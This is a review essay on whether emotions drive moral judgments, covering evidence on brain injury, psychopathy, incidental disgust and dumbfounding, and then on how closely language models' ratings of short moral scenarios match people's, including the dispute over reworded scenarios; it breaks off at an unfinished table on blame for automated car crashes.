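The title makes a stronger claim than data from 14 people can establish. In 8 of the 11 personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit others, the psychopathic group was more permissive than the comparison groups, and in four of those the gap was 20–40%. This difference is in the same direction as the VMPC result, but the study was too small to confirm it or rule it out. A muted cortisol response to a stressful test also doesn't show that someone feels nothing at the thought of killing a stranger.

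Other studies have reached conflicting results on psychopathy. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) lists four that found no effect on dilemma decisions and three that linked psychopathy to more utilitarian answers. Its own result, stated in the title, suggests that the studies conflict partly because what people say they would do can differ from what they call acceptable. A 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues, cited in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgments.

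Researchers also haven't settled whether moral knowledge is intact in psychopathy. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes an online study that asked some Americans whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would find it acceptable. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

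### Amusement before the footbridge

Patients and offenders differ from other people in many ways besides their emotions. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inducing a feeling in randomly chosen volunteers, but that feeling is usually unrelated to the moral question being judged.

Valdesolo and DeSteno (2006), in *Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment*, tried to offset horror with amusement. Participants watched five minutes of either *Saturday Night Live* or a documentary about a small Spanish village, then judged the footbridge and switch cases. The researchers expected comedy to affect only the footbridge case, because the switch case arouses little horror. The comedy viewers were indeed more willing to approve the push. In Pastötter and colleagues' (2013) summary of the explanation, a good mood may weaken the link between a strong moral emotion and the choice that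 normally follows.

Approval of the push is a blunt measure, though. A person may refuse to push because of a rule against killing, or simply because they would rather do nothing. The CNI model, named after its three quantities, separates these. C is the probability that the consequences settle the answer, N is the probability that a moral norm settles it if the consequences don't, and I is the probability of choosing inaction if neither does. In a standard sacrificial dilemma,

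P(refuse) = (1 − C) × N + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × I

Researchers estimate sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and general preference for inaction (I) by adding versions of each dilemma in which the norm calls for action or the benefit is too small to justify the harm. With invented values of C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6, the chance of refusing to cause harm in the original dilemma is 56%. If amusement lowered N to 0.3 and changed nothing else, that chance would fall to about 50%.

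In *Effects of incidental emotions on moral dilemma judgments*, Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2018) applied the model in six experiments with 727 participants. Incidental happiness made participants less sensitive to norms but had no comparable effect on their sensitivity to consequences or their preference for inaction. Incidental sadness and anger had no significant effect. An unrelated feeling can therefore affect moral judgment, but the results do not support a general rule that bad feelings make people stricter.

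### The rise and fall of incidental disgust

For some years, experiments on disgust looked like the best evidence for that rule. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Haidt used hypnosis to make participants feel a flash of disgust at a neutral word, and the participants then judged stories containing the word more harshly. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* recounts that some participants even thought characters who were doing nothing wrong were "up to no good". In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues reported that people also judged more harshly after feeling disgust from other sources, including a bad smell.

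The largest effects came from a 2011 experiment in which Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz gave 57 people Swedish Bitters (a herbal digestive), fruit punch or water, and asked them to rate six acts, including taking bribes, shoplifting and eating one's own dead dog. The bitter group, which had only 15 people in the final analysis, judged more harshly than the water group (d = 1.09) and the punch group (d = 1.22), where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 1.09 means that about 86% of the bitter group judged more harshly than the average water drinker, compared with 50% if the drink had no effect.

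Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, then pooled 50 published and unpublished experimental results. The average effect was d = 0.11, which lowers the 86% to about 54%. After they corrected for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more easily, the average effect was d = −0.01. The uncorrected effect was strongest for tastes and smells, and Schnall and colleagues replied that these might be especially potent.

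In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020) retested the bitter drink by combining 11 replications with a total of 1,137 participants. They used the original stories and, where possible, the same drinks. The bitter drink worked as intended, with participants rating it 5.84 out of 7 for disgust, compared with 1.36 for water. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average wrongness rating was 70.65 after the bitter drink, 68.94 after water and 71.29 after the sweet drink.

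The comparison with the sweet drink is the strongest evidence against the disgust account. In one of the team's analyses, bitters produced significantly harsher judgments than water, and the gap was clearer among people who hadn't guessed the study's purpose (72.42 against 67.90). But in that group the sweet drink scored 72.15. Disgust is a poor explanation if a pleasant fruit punch has the same effect as bitters, and Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that drinking anything with a flavor might be responsible. The six ratings weren't very consistent with one another, so combining them could hide a small effect, but the separate stories didn't show one either.

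Disgust does not clearly make moral judgments harsher than other unpleasant experiences do. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people judge offenses while holding one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water, and the ice water produced the harshest judgments. In their second study, however, the vomit group recommended harsher punishment for offenses against purity than for other offenses, while the ice-water group did the opposite. More recently, *Age and moral disgust* (2025) found no harsher judgments after people saw disgusting pictures very briefly, but the participants never reported whether they felt disgusted, so the study adds only weak evidence against an effect of disgust.

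These failures concern disgust caused by a drink, a smell or a picture. They don't show whether people judge eating the dog more harshly because it disgusts them. That is much harder to test, because an experimenter can't easily make an act more disgusting without changing what happens in the story. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (2022) finds wide agreement that people use the language of disgust about some moral violations and sometimes feel disgust at them, but continuing dispute about nearly everything else.

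### Judgments without reasons

Haidt's case for intuition also rests on the moral dumbfounding people show over the story of the brother and sister. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes the evidence, which comes from an unpublished experiment with University of Virginia students. Haidt and his colleagues also gave the students a story about cannibalism, and asked them to drink juice that had contained a sterilized cockroach and to sign away their souls after death. For comparison, they included a dilemma about stealing to save a loved one's life, where they expected ordinary reasoning. The students mostly condemned the incest and cannibalism and balked at the juice and the contract, and the researchers had predicted that they would struggle to say why.

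In 2015 Royzman, Kim and Leeman proposed the simpler explanation that the students had reasons but the experimenter refused to accept them. Many people don't believe the story's assurance that nothing bad will come of the incest, and others think that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself. When Royzman and his colleagues excluded participants who endorsed either reason, hardly any dumbfounding remained.

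McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that ticking a reason on a list doesn't show that a person's judgment is based on it. Someone whose real reason is possible harm should mention harm without prompting and apply the same standard to other cases, such as other risky activities. Few participants met these stricter criteria, and dumbfounding reappeared under them. *Just wrong?* (2023), by McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, also found dumbfounded responses in samples from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa.

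Dumbfounding is probably real, though less common than the early descriptions imply. The evidence linking it to emotion is weaker, because a missing reason doesn't show that a feeling took its place. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* (2021), also from McHugh's group, explains dumbfounding without giving emotion any special role. On this account, people constantly hear that taboo acts such as incest are wrong but almost never hear anyone discuss why, so they learn the judgment without the reasons for it.

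### First answers and second thoughts

Greene's theory predicts that people who accept the sacrifice will often start with an intuition against it and then override it by thinking. In 2019 Bago and De Neys tested this by asking participants for two answers to each dilemma. Participants gave the first answer against a deadline while holding a pattern of dots in memory, which left little room for deliberation. They then gave the second with as much time as they liked. Most of those who favored saving the larger number in their final answer had already chosen that in their first.

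This counts against the simple picture in which people intuitively reject harm and then correct themselves by reasoning. It shows that a quick moral judgment can favor either side, so speed doesn't indicate whether a judgment came from an aversion to harm. The first answer may still have involved emotion, since concern for five lives can be as immediate as horror at pushing someone.

The footbridge pattern is much better established than any explanation of it. In 2022 Bago and a large international team repeated trolley experiments in 45 countries. People everywhere were less accepting of a sacrifice that required physical force, such as a push, than of one that didn't. In Western countries, force mattered more when the death was the means of saving the others, but the evidence for that combined effect elsewhere was inconclusive. The study did not measure feelings, and either a learned aversion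 to pushing or an unconscious rule about physical contact would produce these answers.

### How well the three claims hold up

The evidence moderately supports the claim that integral emotion causes moral judgments in a narrow class of hard cases, where a repellent act would save more people than it harms. This evidence comes mainly from the VMPC studies, and the skin conductance results are consistent with them. The broader claim that no one can condemn an act without feeling something is very probably false. Patients with severely reduced guilt and empathy still rejected every act that nearly everyone else rejected, and many people with psychopathy give ordinary answers.

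There is little evidence that incidental emotion, meaning emotion unrelated to the act being judged, makes moral judgments harsher. The best current estimate of disgust's effect is close to zero, and happiness seems to make some dilemma judgments more permissive. Whether integral emotion, which the act itself provokes, amplifies a judgment is mostly untested, so the failed replications with incidental emotion don't count against that idea.

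The claim that emotion follows judgment is plausible in particular cases and fits most of the brain scans, but almost none of these experiments tested it directly. If emotion always follows judgment, the VMPC patients are hard to explain, because their answers changed after their injuries. The injuries would have to have changed those answers in some other way, such as by causing the patients to neglect intentions.

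## Comparing ratings of short moral scenarios

Patients with blunted emotions still condemn the acts that nearly everyone condemns. A system trained only on text might therefore do well on clear cases too. Many comparisons of models with people, including early ones that predate ChatGPT, have used such cases, each described in a sentence or two.

### BERT and Delphi

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, worked with BERT, a Google model from 2018 that learned by filling in missing words, mainly in English books and Wikipedia. BERT turns a sentence into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The researchers chose verbs that ranged from clearly good to clearly bad, such as "help" and "steal", and put them into questions like "Should I steal?". They then looked for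 the single direction along which the resulting points spread out most. Good and bad verbs fell toward opposite ends of it, so they called it BERT's moral direction. A new phrase gets its moral score from its position along that line:

score = u · m

Here u is the list of numbers for the phrase and m is the direction. Dividing by the most extreme score, which belonged to "kill people", puts every score between −1 and 1.

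For comparison, 29 students answered 117 such questions with yes or no, and a second group answered online. An act's human score was the share of people who said yes. A 2023 article by Dillion and colleagues gives the correlation between the model and people in this work as 0.79. That is impressive for a model that nobody had trained to judge anything, and it suggests that ordinary writing contains enough information to sort acts roughly into good and bad. The choice of verbs helped, though, because a set that includes both love and theft is likely to range widely from good to bad.

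The share of people who answer yes also measures consensus more than severity. If everyone says no to both "Should I steal?" and "Should I kill?", the two acts get the same human score. And the result depends on who answers. BERT scored having a gun negatively in every context the researchers tried, even self-defense. People's opinions on this varied, but the students' answers matched BERT's.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, which learned about morality much more directly. Its developers collected 1.7 million crowdworker judgments of everyday situations from existing datasets and trained a language model on them. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), the model had already been trained on a set of commonsense questions, and it classifies acts as good, neutral or bad. Delphi's agreement with crowdworkers shows that a model can generalize from a huge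 number of labeled examples, but we can learn little from it about how much a model picks up from unlabeled text.

### GPT-3.5 and 464 scenarios

The 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues needed far fewer labeled examples. Its scenarios came from five published papers and ranged from yelling at a server and stealing a parking space to saving someone from being hit by a car. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) 16 of the scenarios with human ratings, then had it rate the other 464 on a scale from −4 to 4. Its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95.

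The researchers had doubted that a language model could do this. GPT-3.5 also outperformed Delphi, which had learned from about 100,000 times as many labeled judgments, although the article doesn't report the margin. Some of the rise from BERT's 0.79 to 0.95 surely reflects rapid progress in the models, but the two studies used different acts and different human scores, so the figures don't measure that progress alone.

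The five papers appeared between 2015 and 2022, so GPT-3.5 may have been trained on their scenarios, possibly along with the ratings. Dillion and colleagues report checking for leakage to make sure that the model had not simply memorized them. Such checks can rule out recitation more easily than exposure, so scenarios written after the model's training provide a better test.

In one of the five datasets, the researchers also compared GPT-3.5 with men, women and different age groups separately, and every correlation was above 0.93. These correlations don't show that the model can predict how the groups differ. If men and women rank the acts in nearly the same order, a model that matches one group will also match the other.

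The researchers attribute the match to the explicit signs of intent, damage and a vulnerable victim in the scenarios. These are the elements of the dyadic theory, which co-author Kurt Gray helped develop. The researchers did not test this explanation, for example by checking whether the match was worse for scenarios that leave out the victim.

The model's mistakes do fit it, however. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues suggest that the model does poorly when intuitions compete, such as loyalty to a team against good sportsmanship, or avoiding direct harm against protecting one's comrades. A simpler explanation is that the model relied too much on visible harm. A disloyal coach injures nobody, while killing an enemy in war involves an agent, damage and a victim.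 Two examples aren't enough to choose between these explanations, especially since the researchers picked them after seeing the results.

Dillion and colleagues called their finding "just one anecdote". They advised psychologists to let data from language models shift their expectations only slightly.

### The same model, with a different verdict

Matthew Grizzard, a communication researcher at Ohio State University, and his colleagues wrote one of the five papers that supplied the scenarios. Grizzard later led the study *ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments* (2025), published in *Scientific Reports*. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), his team had 940 people rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, and compared their average ratings with predictions from GPT-4o and text-davinci-003, the model Dillion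 and colleagues had tested.

Grizzard's team also found high correlations, but on 52 of the 60 situations, the models' ratings differed from people's by what Ohio State University describes as a clear and meaningful gap. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

The two models also gave only nine and 16 different scores across the 60 situations, while the human averages took 57 different values. This is partly because an average over many raters can fall almost anywhere on a scale, while a single person rating 60 situations would probably repeat a few favorite numbers too. Still, the models gave identical scores to situations that people rated very differently.

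### Four models in 2026

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, returned to the question with newer models and new human data. Three of them had also worked on the 2023 study. The team recruited 727 people who matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, and had them rate 144 scenarios. Of these, 72 came from the 2023 set, and the other 72 were reworded versions that changed the originals' meaning. The prompts gave the models the scenario and the scale from −4 to 4, with no sample ratings.

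The models were GPT-3.5 (a later version than the 2023 one), GPT-4o-mini from July 2024, GPT-5 from August 2025, and Qwen-3-32B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between the model's ratings and people's, so large misses count heavily.

| Model | r, original scenarios | r, new scenarios | MSE, original | MSE, new |
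|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.56 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Across all 144 scenarios, the correlations ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. The new scenarios are unlikely to be in the models' training data, so memorization can't explain most of the match, though each is a variation on a published scenario. The models also did not receive the 16 sample ratings from 2023, so these evidently aren't needed for a high correlation.

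The models rank differently by error. MSE over all the scenarios was 1.92 for GPT-3.5, 1.37 for GPT-4o-mini, 1.00 for GPT-5 and 0.57 for Qwen. The square roots give typical errors of about 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.75 points. On the new scenarios, GPT-5 and Qwen had the same correlation, but GPT-5's MSE was nearly twice as large.

To see how much of this could be noise in the human data, the researchers randomly split the raters in half 1,000 times. The two halves' averages for a scenario differed by 0.23 points on average. The researchers rightly warn that a statistically significant gap between a model and people needn't matter in practice, but the models' errors are several times larger than 0.23 points. This comparison slightly favors the models, because each half contains only half of the raters and both halves are noisy.

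The models' stated confidence doesn't help identify their inaccurate ratings. GPT-5's confidence in a rating was unrelated to its error (r = −0.02), and GPT-4o-mini's errors tended to be larger when it reported more confidence (r = 0.20).

### How both sets of numbers can be right

The 2026 preprint also reports that the average ratings from GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen were not detectably higher or lower than people's. GPT-3.5 rated the original scenarios too negatively, by about 0.4 points. Dillion and colleagues suggest that newer models may capture human moral judgments better than older ones. That may be true, but comparing averages can't detect the error that Grizzard's team described. If a model rates good acts too high and bad acts too low, the errors cancel out.

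Mean squared error has three parts, which makes this easier to see:

MSE = (M − H)² + (s_M − s_H)² + 2(1 − r) × s_M × s_H

M is the model's average rating over all the scenarios, and H is people's. The standard deviations s_M and s_H measure how widely the model's ratings and people's average ratings spread across the scenarios. The parts are therefore an overall lean, a difference in spread, and scatter. The correlation affects only the scatter, and the test for directional bias checks only the lean, so neither would reveal a difference in spread.

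The published figures imply that GPT-5's ratings were spread either more widely or more narrowly than people's. On the original scenarios, its correlation was 0.98, its MSE was 0.90 and its lean was almost exactly zero. If the two sets of ratings had the same spread, scatter would have to account for the whole 0.90. Both sets would then need a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, but the largest possible on a scale from −4 to 4 is 4, which occurs when ratings are split evenly between the two ends.

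These figures alone can't show which, but exaggeration is more likely, because Grizzard's team found it in GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. If people's average ratings had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, for example, the standard deviation of GPT-5's ratings would have to be about 3.1.

The 2023 study and Grizzard's can both be right about the same model, because it can put acts in nearly the right order while overstating how good or bad they are. A psychologist who wants to know which of two insults people will find worse needs only the order. But one who wants to know whether people think an insult is a trivial or a serious wrong needs accurate ratings, and the model's would often be misleading.

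Exaggeration is also fairly easy to correct. A researcher could use human ratings for a sample of scenarios to estimate how much the model exaggerates, then shrink all its ratings accordingly. In the GPT-5 example, this would reduce the typical error from about 0.95 points to about 0.46. It wouldn't help with clumping, because rescaling can't separate two situations that received the same score, and it would still require human participants.

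### Why a wide range of acts flatters a model

The scenarios in these studies run from rescues to serious harm, which makes a high correlation much easier to reach. Suppose a model's ratings equal people's averages plus random errors with a standard deviation of e. Then, apart from chance variation,

r = s_H / √(s_H² + e²)

Suppose the errors in a model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.75 points. If people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5, as they might in a mixture of very good and very bad acts, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's averages is 0.96. If the set contains only moderately bad acts and the standard deviation of people's averages is 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.55, even though the model is equally accurate. A correlation calculated only among the bad acts would therefore be a better test of whether a model can tell a minor wrong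 from a serious one.

In the other half of the 2026 preprint, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, estimated the average answers to 36 questions about family values from a survey of 32 countries. Its estimates were typically off by half a point from the averages for all the countries combined. On the 1-to-5 scale that many of the questions used, half a point is an eighth of the scale's length, the same proportion as GPT-5's typical error on the moral scenarios. Yet the correlation was only 0.68 for the family questions, compared with 0.97 for the scenarios. The models and tasks also differ, but the correlation is probably lower mainly because the average answers to the family questions are much closer together.

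A high correlation on short scenarios is therefore good evidence that a model can separate kindness from cruelty and correctly rank scenarios that differ widely in severity. It is weak evidence about cases where people hesitate, which are rare in these sets and which GPT-3.5 had trouble with when they did appear.

The scenarios are also easy because whoever wrote them has already interpreted the events. Snoswell and colleagues point out that evaluations of models mostly use carefully curated cases. The writer of "stealing a parking space", for example, had already decided that the act was theft. A driver who watched it happen would first have to work out whether the other car had been waiting and whether its driver had noticed. The ratings don't show whether a model could work this out.

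## Whether models follow meaning or wording

Even when a scenario's writer has already interpreted the events, a reader still has to understand the sentence. A model might rate "stealing a parking space" as wrong because it responds to the act described, or because sentences containing "stealing" usually come with condemnation. Ordinary scenarios can't distinguish these explanations because the wording and the meaning suggest the same verdict. Schröder and colleagues tried to distinguish them by changing a few words in each of 30 scenarios, including the one with the elderly mosquito at the elevator, so that each described a different act.

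### What training on text gives reason to expect

Their prediction that models would fail rests on the idea of generalization in machine learning. A system generalizes when it does well on data it wasn't trained on. There is good reason to expect this if the new data come from the same source as the training data. A program trained on ten years of Dutch weather should be able to forecast the eleventh year, but that gives no reason to trust its forecasts for the Sahara.

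LLMs are trained on strings of tokens. Schröder and colleagues argue that this justifies expecting suitable text when a prompt's wording resembles the training text, but not expecting humanlike answers when only the meaning is similar. They accept that post-training makes a model's answers more appropriate, but think the limit remains because post-training also works on text. A psychologist who wants to replace participants with a model needs it to generalize by meaning, because a study is only worth running if it asks something new.

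The paper cites some earlier failures that fit this argument. Language models have often treated "good" and "bad" as near equivalents, though larger models do so less. In other research, models did well on a familiar test of whether they can follow what a character in a story believes. But when the researchers made a container in the story transparent, so that the character could see inside, the models overlooked the change.

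Still, this argument concerns only what training guarantees, and a model may do better than that. Writers continue differently after "wrongfully convicted" than after "rightfully convicted", so a model that treated the two phrases alike would predict text badly, and training would tend to correct it. But the correction will be weak where one of the phrases is rare, as "rightfully convicted" is in writing about campaigns to free prisoners.

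### A proof about learning from examples

Schröder and colleagues also rely on a theorem from *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). In their simplified version, no feasible amount of computing is enough to find a model that responds like a human to every possible input just by observing human behavior. Developers trained LLMs on such observations with a feasible amount of computing, so LLMs must respond differently from people to some inputs.

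The theorem concerns a task called AI-by-Learning. A learner receives samples of situations paired with human behavior and has to find a program A, within a length limit, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

Here s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of behaviors that would pass as human in that situation, and B is the set of all possible behaviors. The fraction is the chance that a randomly picked behavior would pass, and ε is a small margin. The program therefore only has to do slightly better than guessing.

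The proof links this task to a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable, meaning that no method can solve large cases in a practical amount of time. Given sample inputs with yes-or-no answers, one must decide whether some short program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than chance. Someone with a learner that could solve AI-by-Learning could run it on these samples and check whether the resulting program did better than chance. That would solve the intractable problem, so no such learner can exist.

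Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that this works only if the learner can cope with samples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behavior is one highly structured source. The proof shows that every efficient learner fails on some source, but not that human behavior is such a source. Guerzhoy points out that the same reasoning would also imply that no system can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks classify well. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

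This objection is convincing. Any real learner also has a design that makes some patterns easier to learn than others, and a good fit between the design and the source can make a hard problem manageable. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, states the theorem with a similar condition, that it holds without additional assumptions about the class of models. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behavior is learnable.

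Even if the theorem applied to human behavior, it wouldn't identify the inputs on which a model fails, which might be sentences nobody would ever write. Experiments are needed to find out whether models misjudge short moral scenarios after a small change in wording.

### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

Schröder and colleagues reworded 30 scenarios from the 2023 GPT-3.5 study. Their 374 participants rated either the originals or the reworded versions. They tested GPT-4o-mini (labeled "GPT-4" in their tables), GPT-3.5-Turbo, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and CENTAUR. CENTAUR is the same Llama model further trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, and its developers present it as a simulator of human behavior.

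Three items show the method:

- People approved of working on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60), and so did GPT-4o-mini (3.86). When "rightfully" replaced "wrongfully", people's average fell to −1.35, but the model's hardly moved, at 3.81.
- Taking a shortcut on a marathon course in order to win got −2.51 from people and −3.80 from the model. The new version has the person run on the course in order to win, which is what marathon runners do. People's average rose to 1.22, while the model's slipped to −3.90.
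- Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him got −2.94 and −3.90. Changing one letter turned "shame" into "shave". People then gave an average of 0.48, and the model gave −3.82.

The full results follow the same pattern. The shift in the last column is the average distance between a scenario's original and reworded ratings, in points on the scale from −4 to 4.

| Rater | r with people, original | r with people, reworded | r between own original and reworded ratings | Mean shift |
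|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the reworded scenarios correlated with people's at 0.53. People's ratings of the original scenarios predict their ratings of the reworded ones just as well (0.54), so the model was about as useful for ranking the reworded scenarios as people's answers to the originals. The published averages also show that people's average rating changed sign in eight of the 30 pairs, though only barely in one, while GPT-4o-mini's never did. The model's average error roughly tripled, from 0.9 points on the original scenarios to 2.8 on the reworded ones.

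Part of the fall in correlation was unavoidable, because people's average ratings covered a narrower range after rewording. In every pair, the average was closer to neutral for the reworded version than for the original, and the standard deviation of those averages shrank from about 2.9 points to 1.3. But the narrower range alone would have reduced GPT-4o-mini's correlation only from 0.99 to about 0.95.

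Llama and CENTAUR did somewhat better. After correction for multiple tests, the correlation between each model's two sets of ratings was not significantly higher than people's. However, separate regression lines for each model and for people fitted the data better than a shared line (p = 0.007 for Llama and 0.003 for CENTAUR), so the models' ratings still changed differently from people's.

These differences between models complicate the argument from generalization. All four learned from text, yet Llama's ratings shifted nearly three times as much as GPT-4o-mini's, so training on text doesn't determine how closely a model follows the wording. But CENTAUR's millions of extra human responses gave it no advantage over plain Llama, which suggests that more data from existing experiments may not help with unfamiliar sentences.

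### The reply: confusing sentences

Dillion and colleagues replied in June 2026 that many of the reworded scenarios are barely intelligible. One describes someone rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. If people can't tell what such a sentence means, their average rating isn't a meaningful target, and we learn little about a model when it fails to match that rating.

Participants rated how confusing each scenario was. The 30 reworded scenarios averaged 2.70, compared with 1.45 for the originals and 1.58 for the team's own 72 rewrites, which varied the help or harm caused, the victim's vulnerability or the agent's intention. People also disagreed more about the 30 reworded scenarios than about the 72 rewrites, with average standard deviations of 1.66 and 1.37.

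The team then measured how much larger the models' errors were on reworded scenarios than on the originals. For the 30 pairs from Schröder and colleagues, this gap averaged 1.08 points across GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B. It fell to 0.63 after the researchers controlled for how confusing people found each version, and to 0.44 after they also controlled for how much people disagreed. The last figure was not significantly different from zero.

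The models' correlations with people were 0.89 to 0.95 for the team's own rewrites, and the gap was only 0.08 points before any controls. Dillion and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures were probably due in large part to unstable human ratings of confusing sentences. They add that models may be more robust to rewording than critics think, as long as the new sentence makes sense.

### How far the reply succeeds

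The reply shows that confusion matters, and some of the reworded items, such as the elderly mosquito, are poor tests. But the remaining gap of 0.44 is too uncertain to dismiss. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so thirty pairs are too few to distinguish no gap from one as large as the gap before any adjustment.

Confusion also can't explain failures on sentences that are easy to understand. The items about the prisoners, the marathon and the beard all describe possible acts, as do others. People were roughly neutral (−0.47) about someone who finds an expensive briefcase and tries to locate its key, but GPT-4o-mini rated this 3.74, slightly higher than trying to locate the owner. It gave 3.81 to someone who always pays off their debts before buying food for their children, while people gave −0.32.

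Controlling for disagreement is harder to justify than controlling for confusion. In the 2025 data, people disagreed most about releasing the rightfully convicted prisoners (a standard deviation of 2.93), then about the marathon (2.68). Some of those who approved of releasing the prisoners may think that prison sentences are too long or that prison does more harm than good, which is ordinary moral disagreement. Controlling for it partly excuses a model's failures on contested questions, where a psychologist would most want to know whether the model can be trusted. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes noise in the human averages with genuine disagreement.

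The noise is small in any case, since even the prisoner average has a standard error of only about 0.2 points. GPT-4o-mini missed that average by more than five points. The model's answers also don't look like a response to an unclear or divisive sentence. A judge who was unsure what the marathon sentence meant might reasonably choose a number near the middle, but GPT-4o-mini's ten answers averaged −3.90, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

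The high correlations on the 72 new scenarios are reassuring, but they don't separate meaning from wording as well as Schröder and colleagues' test does. Schröder and colleagues kept the wording nearly fixed while changing the meaning, so a model that followed the wording would miss the change. In the new scenarios both changed, so a model may have reached the right verdict from the new words alone. Dillion and colleagues also don't report how far people's ratings moved between the old and new versions. If most moved only a little, a model that ignored the changes would still have done well.

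The two studies also have only two models in common, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and the 2026 prompts included no sample ratings. For GPT-4o-mini, the published 2025 averages give a gap of about 1.9 points, well above the 1.08 that Dillion and colleagues found across their four models. GPT-5 and Qwen may have lowered that figure, but new human ratings and different prompts could have too. Separate results for each model on the 30 pairs would help settle this, but the reply gives only the combined figure.

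One finding suggests that newer models register more than the surface of a sentence. Dillion and colleagues asked three of the models to predict how confusing people would find each scenario. The predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.31 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.81 for GPT-5. GPT-5 probably couldn't do this if it treated a strange sentence as equivalent to the familiar one it resembles. This doesn't show that its moral ratings change appropriately, since a model could detect that a sentence is odd and still rate the act as it would in the familiar sentence.

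There is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o-mini relied too heavily on familiar wording. But Schröder and colleagues tested four models, none newer than 2025, on 30 sentences of uneven quality, which is not enough to support their conclusion about LLMs in general.

### When only the words change

A model that follows wording can also rate the same act differently when it is reworded. For example, "campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners" and "campaigning to free people whom courts convicted by mistake" describe the same act, so they should get about the same rating. Neither team tested paraphrases like these, and Dillion and colleagues state that their results don't cover changes in surface wording or format.

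Research on other tasks gives grounds for concern that wording and format affect models' answers. Khatun and Brown found in 2023 that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could contradict itself on sensitive topics when they rephrased the prompt. In 2024, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported that the order of the options affects models' answers to multiple-choice questions, and Sclar and colleagues found that formatting choices irrelevant to the question can also affect results. More recent benchmarks, including one from 2025 by Seleznyov and colleagues, suggest that larger models are generally less sensitive to such changes, although even leading models remain somewhat sensitive. Most of this work used general tasks, so it is uncertain how much such changes would affect a moral rating.

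Researchers can reduce errors from order and format by varying the prompt and averaging the answers, as Sauter and Schirmer did with their 60 answers per scenario. Averaging doesn't help when a model misses a change of meaning. GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings of the campaign for the rightfully convicted had a standard deviation of only 0.07, so averaging more of them would have produced the same mistake.

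## Moral dilemmas and controlled changes to a case

Replacing the elderly neighbor at the elevator with a mosquito changes who gets left behind, how much that matters, and how odd the sentence sounds. If a model's judgment stays the same, it is hard to tell which of these changes it failed to detect. Psychologists who study dilemmas therefore try to change one factor at a time, such as whether the agent intends the harm, causes it or merely allows it, uses physical force, or saves five people instead of two. The difference between people's answers to the two versions is the factor's effect. Researchers can then check whether the same change shifts a model's answers in the same direction and by the same amount.

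### How to compute a factor's effect

*Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of a news report from an earlier Chinese experiment. In both, a partly automated car kills a pedestrian. The human driver causes the crash in one version, and the automated driving system causes it in the other. In the earlier experiment, 325 people each read one version and rated, from 1 to 10, how much blame the driver (or the system and its manufacturer) deserved. In 2023, Chu and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same question in 180 separate chats.

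| Rater | Blame, human driver | Blame, machine | Difference | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
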